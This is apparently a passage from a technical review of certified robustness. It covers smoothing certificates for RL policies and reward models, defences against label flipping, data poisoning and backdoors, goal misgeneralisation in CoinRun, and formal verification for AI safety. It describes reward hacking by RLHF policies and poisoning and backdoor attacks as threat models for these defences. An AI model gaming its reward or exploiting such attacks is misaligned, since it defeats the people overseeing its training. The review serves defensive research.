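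The search requires a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, and it must be able to return to earlier states and try other actions. The certificate covers only the state from which the search began. If two actions are possible at 20 steps, there can be about a million paths, although the search skips those that can't lower the minimum. Some searches took four to five days.

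Kumar and colleagues point out that a deterministic game makes robustness trivial, since a policy could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen. To prevent this, they used versions of the Atari games that randomly repeat some of the policy's actions. CROP-LoRE's certificates are informative about the policies it tests, but they come from deterministic games, where such memorisation would give perfect robustness.

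Another weakness is that the overall confidence can be very low. Wu and colleagues allow each state's certificate to fail with probability 0.05 and give the overall confidence as $0.95^N$, where $N$ is the number of states the attacker might attack. They argue that $N$ is usually small because real attackers reach only a few steps, but their threat model allows a change at every step. For 200 states, the formula gives a confidence below 0.01%. The published bounds do not correct for this by dividing the failure probability among the states. With 200 states, that correction would restore 95% confidence and raise the sampling margin on each average only from 1.2% to 2.0% of the range.

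Another CROP method smooths the whole episode and bounds a percentile of the return. When $\varepsilon\sqrt H=\sigma$, it bounds the median return under attack using the 16th percentile of the unattacked returns. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover adaptive attackers. However, the policy smoothing theorem gives the same formula with $B=\varepsilon\sqrt H$, so the percentile bound holds against adaptive attackers too.

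### Certified and attacked returns

The certification gap for returns is the return a policy earns under a stated attack minus its certified return at the same budget. Both papers report most of these results as curves. Wu and colleagues give a few certified values for 200 steps of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. RadialRL and SA-MDP are training methods that aim to make policies robust to small changes in the observation.

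| Budget per step | Training method | Certified return | With more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | SA-MDP | 3 at σ = 0.005 | 1 |
| 1.2 | RadialRL | 2 at σ = 0.75 | 1 at σ = 1.0 |
| 1.5 | RadialRL | 1 at σ = 1.5 | 0 at σ = 4.0 |

A change of 1.2 at each of 200 steps has a total length of 17, or nearly 23 times $\sigma$ in the second row. At that budget, the policy-smoothing bound would be almost zero even if all 10,000 sampled episodes had succeeded. CROP-LoRE can certify such large attacks because it runs the actual game to find out what the changed actions lead to. But each decision by its policy requires 10,000 runs of the network, which took Wu and colleagues two to nine seconds.

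The next table compares certified returns with attacks.

| Environment | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, one round | Policy smoothing | Attacked return well above the certified return |
| Cartpole, 200 steps | Policy smoothing | Attacked return well above the certified return |
| Pong, first to 21 goals | Policy smoothing | Certified return too low to be useful |
| Freeway, 200 steps | CROP-LoRE | No gap over a wide range of budgets |
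| Pong, 200 steps | CROP-LoRE | Certified return above zero only for small budgets and little noise |
| Cartpole, 10 steps | CROP-LoRE | No gap unless the budget is large |
| Highway driving, 10 steps | CROP-LoRE | Clear gap for some policies at high σ |

In one-round Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed policy's certified return was higher than an undefended policy's return under attack.

The size of the gap is less certain for the smoothed policies. Kumar and colleagues attacked them with a method adapted from SmoothAdv, using 128 noise samples per step, and cannot tell whether the certificate is loose or the attack is weak. A smoothed policy is harder to attack than a smoothed classifier because it acts on a single noisy observation, so a change that makes a bad action look best on average may still fail on the noise the policy draws.

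The full Pong game shows how the certificate can become loose in long episodes. In the worst-case game, an early attack can ruin all later rewards, but each round of Pong is almost a fresh start. An attacker needs about five times the budget to spoil 25 rounds instead of one. Certifying against that budget would take five times the noise, and a longer game doesn't make the policy any better at playing through heavy noise.

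Where CROP-LoRE has no gap, the attack reached the certified minimum, so the bound was exact for that policy and starting state. Some of these matches were easy to achieve. If $\varepsilon$ is too small to change any action, the certified and attacked returns both equal the ordinary return. Exact matches are also more likely in Freeway because its returns over 200 steps are small whole numbers.

### Teams of agents and better training

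*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) extends action certificates and tree search to teams that share one reward. Certifying the team's joint action as a single class gives small radii. Suppose each of four agents independently chooses its usual action on 90% of noisy copies. All four do so together on only 66%. At $\sigma=0.5$, the certified radius is 0.20 for the joint action and 0.64 for each agent's own action.

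Certifying each agent separately at each step takes 400 tests for four agents over 100 steps, and each test adds a chance of error. Mu and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false certificates among those issued, and weight each test by how much the agent matters to the team's reward. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the probability of any false certificate, so it is better suited to surveying a team's weak points than to claiming that no agent will fail. They then use a tree search to look for the lowest team reward under the certified perturbation. They tested teams of two and four agents in two environments, with two standard training methods, QMIX and VDN.

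*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) keeps the policy-smoothing certificate and changes the training. Earlier policies were trained on noisy observations, but their training loss did not reward a larger certified radius. The radius for a whole episode has no usable gradient, so CAMP adds a loss based on a certified radius at each step, which can distort the Q-network's estimates of future reward. CAMP therefore trains a reference network in the ordinary way and a second network to imitate its actions while increasing the radius.

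Wang and colleagues report that CAMP achieves up to twice the certified expected return of earlier training methods. CAMP applies to deep Q-learning with a fixed list of actions, whereas the original certificate also covers continuous actions, such as the acceleration of the underpowered car in the hill-climbing task Mountain Car. Wang and colleagues also note that certified returns fall quickly to zero as the attack budget grows, and that noise lowers a policy's return even without an attack.

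### The reward function is taken as given

These certificates all concern the score a policy earns on a given reward function when someone disturbs its observations. Cullen and colleagues warn that a classifier's certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, and a certified score has the same limitation if the reward function measures the wrong thing. The certificates also do not cover an attacker who changes the rewards or poisons the training data.

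The experiments show that what a certificate covers depends on how the reward is defined. Kumar and colleagues removed the fuel penalty from Mountain Car, so their certificate covers whether the car arrives in time but not how much fuel it burns. Wu and colleagues replaced negative scores with zero in one game so that the tree search could skip more paths. In their highway task, the car earns more for driving fast, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions. A lower bound on the total does not show how much came from speed, so a policy that sometimes crashes could still have a high certified return.

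The policy-smoothing theorem can certify the absence of collisions directly, because it applies to any yes-or-no outcome of an episode. If 99% of unattacked episodes have no collision, at least 90.8% will have none under an attack with a budget of $\sigma$. The designer still has to choose collisions as the outcome to certify and define them correctly.

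## Whether an objective can be certified

A certified return takes the reward function as given, and it does not show what the policy would do if the reward moved away from the things that usually accompany it. Whether we can certify an objective depends on what the word means:

- A scoring function is a program that rates outcomes, such as the points counter in a game or a learned reward model.
- The return is the total score that a policy earns, which Kumar and colleagues showed how to bound.
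- The training signal is the data that shaped the system, such as labels, recorded rewards and people's preferences.
- The goal pursued is what the system's behaviour works towards, including in situations that did not occur in training.

Smoothing requires a function that we can run on noisy inputs. A scoring function qualifies, and so does the whole process of training a model on a dataset and using it to make a prediction. The goal a system pursues does not qualify, because no part of the program takes a situation as input and returns the goal.

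### Learned reward models

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The chatbot (the policy) then learns to write answers that score highly.

We can smooth a reward model by adding Gaussian noise to the numbers that represent the text and averaging the scores. If the scores run from 0 to 1, the bound on average scores applies directly. Suppose a bad answer has an average score of 0.2. A change of length $0.5\sigma$ can raise this to at most 0.37, but a change of length $3\sigma$ could raise it to 0.98, so the bound is almost useless at that distance. We also can't use the bound to check whether 0.2 was the right score.

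A policy in training can move much further than $3\sigma$, because it can write a completely different answer. Training pushes it towards answers that the reward model overrates. The score then keeps rising while the quality people care about stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Smoothing might make some reward hacking harder. If a reward model wrongly gives full marks in a small region that contains 1% of the noisy samples, that region adds at most 1% of full marks to the average score, so the policy gains little by finding it. This is an inference from the averaging, not a published result. Smoothing would not help against a broad error, such as overrating every long answer.

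Direct work on certifying reward models is scarce. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but they consider changes to the reward model's weights rather than to the text. For each prompt, the policy generates several answers. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and training makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if negative. Ono and colleagues argue that reward hacking often happens because the advantage has the wrong sign.

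The last layer of the reward model multiplies a list of features $h_j$ for answer $j$ by weights $w$. If $\bar h$ is the group's average list of features, the advantage is $A_j = w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$. Changing the weights by a vector of length $\tau$ changes the advantage by at most $\tau\|h_j-\bar h\|$, so its sign stays the same as long as $\tau$ is smaller than

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

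This radius is exact and requires no random sampling. During training, the method multiplies each advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\varepsilon$ is the assumed error in the weights. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, an answer with a radius of 0.5 keeps 80% of its influence. For an answer with a radius of 0.05, the factor is −1, so training pushes in the opposite direction. The method chooses $\varepsilon$ for each batch so that a set share of the answers, 40% in one experiment, have radii below $\varepsilon$ and are reversed in this way.

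Ono and colleagues measured reward hacking by using a separate "gold" model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. The gold model scored the smallest policy's summaries above human-written ones 21.0% of the time after ordinary training, compared with 60.0% for the new method. The new method had the highest win rate in five of six settings. In the sixth, its win rate was 66.0%, compared with 78.3% for another method and 66.9% for ordinary training.

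These comparisons are somewhat generous to all the methods, because the researchers also used the gold model's win rate to choose each method's settings. A developer who could measure true preferences this well would have less need for a reward model. The new method still needs the usual penalty for moving far from the original policy. When the penalty was very small, the gold score collapsed with or without the new method.

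The radius measures how sensitive a sign is to perturbation, not whether the sign is correct. If a reward model overrates long answers by a wide margin, their signs could have large radii, and training would continue to favour long answers.

### Certifying predictions against changed labels

An attacker can also alter the data a system learns from, which is known as data poisoning. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, defend against attackers who change labels. They observe that the function we smooth need not be a classifier. It can be the whole procedure of training on a dataset and then classifying one test input. For two classes, their certificate works as follows:

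1. Flip each training label independently with probability $q$.
2. Train a classifier on the resulting labels and classify the test input.
3. Compute a lower bound $p$ on the probability that the more common answer comes up over all random flips.
4. Certify this answer against any change to $r$ training labels, as long as

$$r\le\frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

The formula compares the random labels produced from the original and altered datasets. Each label the attacker changes adds $(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$ to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The majority answer cannot change while the total is below $-\frac12\ln(4p(1-p))$. With $p=0.99$, the formula certifies the answer against any 19 changed labels when $q=0.4$, but not against even one when $q=0.1$. A tighter calculation certifies about twice as many changes for the same vote.

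Training thousands of networks on random labels would take too long, so Rosenfeld and colleagues fit a linear classifier by least squares to features from an existing network. The classifier's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that do not depend on the labels. The Chernoff bound then gives $p$ without sampling, so the certificate has no failure probability.

The calculation can also establish vote shares that no feasible sample could confirm. At $q=0.0001$, certifying robustness to 23 changed labels with the formula above requires the losing class to receive less than about $10^{-184}$ of the vote.

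One test used 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. An attacker who could change 23 labels, choosing them separately for each test image, could fool an undefended classifier on more than 99% of the test images. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same attacker. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% when the attacker could change 175 of the 50,000 labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own classifiers, and the results were reasonably close to the certified values, which suggests that the certification gap is modest.

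The features must come from a source the attacker cannot influence. If a network learned them from the poisoned labels, changing a label would also change the features, and the certificate would not cover that change.

### Splitting the training data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) protects against inserted and deleted training examples as well as changed labels, and it works with deep networks. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of $k$ groups, using only the example's content. The method then trains one network per group and returns the class that most networks predict.

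Inserting or deleting an example affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 31 of 50 networks choose class $A$ and 12 choose the runner-up. After nine insertions or deletions, $A$ still has at least 22 votes and the runner-up at most 21. Altering an example counts as a deletion followed by an insertion, so $A$ also still wins if four examples are altered. The guarantee is deterministic, provided that training each network on the same data always gives the same result.

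| Dataset | Networks | Clean accuracy | Changes for which certified accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |

Using more networks makes larger certificates possible, but each network learns from fewer examples. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 networks to 250 lowered both accuracy and robustness. Nine changes are only 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

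*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example in several networks. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if learning a task takes at least $n$ clean examples, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. If this is true, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learner, so a large improvement would have to come from networks that learn from fewer examples.

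The same idea could protect a reward model, although this is an inference rather than an experimental result. A developer could group the preference data by annotator, train a reward model on each group and let the models vote on which of two answers is better. A dishonest annotator could then change only one vote, however many comparisons they had labelled.

### Backdoors and recorded experience

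In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters some training examples so that the model misbehaves when a test input contains a particular trigger. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets separate limits on the number of altered examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label and the change to the test input. The defence draws a random sample of the training set, adds noise to the features and sometimes the labels, and trains a model. It repeats this up to 10,000 times, adds noise to the test input and takes a vote among the models.

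The usual half-space proof is impractical here because there are too many possible samples to calculate how likely each noisy dataset is. Rose and Oprea instead use f-divergences, which compare two distributions by averaging a function of the ratio of their densities. They bound the divergence for each possible number of altered examples in a sample, then average these bounds, weighted by how often each number occurs.

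Suppose an attacker alters 1% of 10,000 training examples, each by an ℓ2 distance of up to $\sigma$, and each model trains on 100 examples drawn at random. About 63% of these samples contain an altered example. Without feature noise, we would have to assume that the attacker controls the vote of every model trained on such a sample. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the features, a bound based on total variation, a simple f-divergence, limits the change in any vote share to 29 percentage points. An answer with 80% of a two-class vote would therefore keep its majority.

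On a task with only the digits 1 and 7, Rose and Oprea keep a certified accuracy of over 45% when a backdoor attacker alters 2% of the training set. An earlier method that adds noise to the full dataset gives no useful certificate when more than 0.5% is altered. However, a classifier that always gives the same digit would be right about half the time under any attack.

On MNIST, the benefit of limiting the feature changes was large when the attacker could move each altered image by an ℓ2 distance of 1, but almost gone at a distance of 2. Label noise improved on plain random sampling only on tasks with two classes. Rose and Oprea say the best balance between sampling and noise is not yet well understood.

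Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, certify policies that learn from recorded episodes without interacting with the environment. They add noise during training so that the learned policy satisfies differential privacy with respect to the recorded data. If the return runs from 0 to $b$ and the average without an attack is $J$, the average after poisoning is at least

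$$e^{-\beta}(J-b\gamma),$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the privacy parameters for the number of changes that the attacker can make. If $\gamma$ is negligible, keeping half of the return requires $\beta$ to be at most 0.69. A version based on Rényi divergence gives higher bounds. A separate certificate covers the action that the policies most often choose in a given state.

In the Atari game Freeway, Liu and colleagues certify at least half of the return when the attacker poisons 7.17% of the recorded episodes, or 70 out of 976. In Breakout, another Atari game, the figure is 2.05%. They compare the Freeway result with 0.008% for COPA, a method from 2022. But 0.008% of 976 episodes is less than one, so the COPA figure must come from a different dataset. In a more direct comparison of certificates for actions, the largest number of poisoned episodes that the new method tolerated was about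 five times COPA's.

The training noise can lower returns even without an attack. In Freeway, it reduced the average return of one type of policy from 20.1 to about 16. The certified return is an average over random training runs, so a single trained policy could do worse. Liu and colleagues estimated this average from 50 policies that played ten games each. Their confidence bound treats all 500 games as independent, but games played by the same policy are related, so the stated confidence may be too high.

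All of these certificates compare a system with the one the same procedure would have produced from unaltered data. If honest annotators prefer confident answers to correct ones, a system with a perfect poisoning certificate will still learn that preference.

### An agent that ran past the coin

Even a correct reward and clean data do not determine the goal a trained system pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through randomly generated levels, avoiding obstacles to collect a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

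The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a different goal. In training, running right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one its designers wanted.

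Certificates for small pixel changes could hold on every frame and still miss this failure. If a smoothed agent moves right on 99% of the noisy copies of each frame at $\sigma=0.5$, its action has a certified radius of 1.16. Deleting a five-by-five-pixel coin by changing each colour value by 0.5 is a perturbation of ℓ2 length 4.3, well outside this radius. A larger radius would not reveal the problem either. A certificate that covered the deletion would prove that the agent moves right whether or not the coin is there, and an agent's actions are easier to certify the less they depend on the coin.

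A certificate for the return could also look excellent if we estimated it only from levels with the coin at the end, where the agent earns nearly the full reward.

The experiments also raise doubts about whether the agent has a single goal to certify. The agent had two trained parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and seeing a coin made no noticeable difference to them, so they fit a goal of reaching the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, as if its goal were to move right.

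### What a certificate for a goal would need

A certificate for a system's goal would have to start from a measurable property of its behaviour, because behaviour is what we can observe. It would also need a set of situations, a measure of the distance between them, and a way to sample from the set. In CoinRun, the property could be whether the agent collects the coin, the situations could be levels that differ in the coin's position, and the distance could be how far the coin has moved. The rest of this construction is an inference from the smoothing theorems, as no published work appears to have certified a goal this way.

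The certified property should be an outcome rather than an action. An image classifier should usually give the same answer after a small change to its input, but an agent whose objective is to reach a coin should act differently when the coin moves.

Ignoring the ends of the level, suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ten steps to the coin's position, and the agent collects the coin 95% of the time. The usual bound implies that if we move the centre of the noise by ten steps, the agent still collects it at least 74% of the time.

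This guarantee covers only an average over random coin positions, so the agent could still fail every time the coin is in one narrow stretch of the level. Unlike the noise in policy smoothing, this noise has to move the coin itself, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in the real world.

The bound can also be much lower than the agent's real performance. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also learned to collect them elsewhere. Suppose such an agent succeeds on 95% of levels like those it trained on. If the coin could be anywhere in the level, only a fifth of positions would fall within the tested range, so this evidence alone would guarantee a success rate of 19%. Measured success could be far higher, leaving a gap like the one between certified and empirical robustness.

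Direct testing is simpler for a single known parameter. If an agent collects the coin in 990 of 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives a success rate of at least 97.6% with 99.9% confidence. This bound applies to the average over new levels generated in the same way, but not to the worst level among them.

Two approaches come close to smoothing over meaningful parameters. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a generator to produce realistic variations of an image and adds Gaussian noise to the generator's internal code rather than to the pixels. The certificate covers the variations that small changes to this code produce, so its value depends on how well the generator matches real changes. Aounon Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that randomising inputs within a family of transformations limits how far a model's average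 accuracy can fall when the data shift within that family. Both approaches certify predictions, and the user must still choose the examples or transformations that define a relevant change.

This choice is the main obstacle to certifying goals. Once we know that the coin's position matters, we can vary it in training, and Langosco and colleagues found that doing so in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure. But other features may coincide with the reward without anyone noticing. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. A certificate over every position of the yellow line would not have shown whether the agent was following colour or shape.

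More variety in training does not always help as quickly as it did in CoinRun. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, agents kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large area. *CoinRun* (2023) tries a different remedy, letting an agent keep learning in levels with a moved coin without telling it the reward. It reports that this agent generalises correctly, but this remedy also requires access to the new levels.

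Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for goal misgeneralisation. The first step estimates the probability that a system's behaviour is explained by a reward it is trying to maximise rather than by a fixed rule without a goal. The second estimates which reward fits best. One could in principle smooth the resulting probabilities, because they lie between 0 and 1. In a small grid world, the first step gave a 0.9999 probability of pursuing a goal both for a policy with the right goal and for one with the wrong goal. Telling the two apart requires the second step, which needs a list of possible rewards and quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

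### Proving safety from a specification and a world model

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a broader kind of guarantee in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

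This approach does not require identifying the goal a system pursues. For CoinRun, the specification could be that the agent collects the coin in at least 99% of levels, and the world model could contain the game's rules and every position where a coin may appear. An agent that always runs right would fail verification, whatever its goal. The guarantee would also cover changes, such as moving the coin, that are far too large for a pixel-level certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that highly capable or safety-critical systems need this kind of assurance because tests can cover only some of the situations they will meet.

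Andrew Dickson objected later in 2024, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs apply to systems of symbols with fully stated rules. Biology, chemistry and most practical situations have no complete set of rules. Even if they did, a proof about a real event would need accurate data on its starting conditions, and that data is often impossible to collect. He therefore doubts that formal verification will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

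In CoinRun, for example, a world model built from the training levels would always have the coin at the end of the level. The verifier could then correctly prove that an agent that runs right collects the coin, but the agent would still fail once the coin moved. A mistake in the specification would cause the same failure. A designer who had seen only the training levels might well have written "reach the end of the level", because in those levels it was equivalent to collecting the coin.

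Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the world model, and they allow this model to include uncertainty. If nobody knows where the coin will be, the model can permit every position, and the proof must then cover them all. This makes the guarantee depend less on any one assumption, but if the model permits too much, there may be nothing useful left to prove. Another safeguard is to compare the world model's predictions with events during deployment and switch to a simpler backup system if they disagree, though this helps only if the disagreement appears before the harm.

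Another reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets other people inspect and correct them. This is an advantage over a test suite whose assumptions nobody has recorded. The advantage is greatest for narrow tasks with well-understood physics, such as controlling a machine within fixed limits. Certifying a general chatbot is much harder, because the specification would need a mathematical definition of harm and the world model would have to predict how people respond to what they read.
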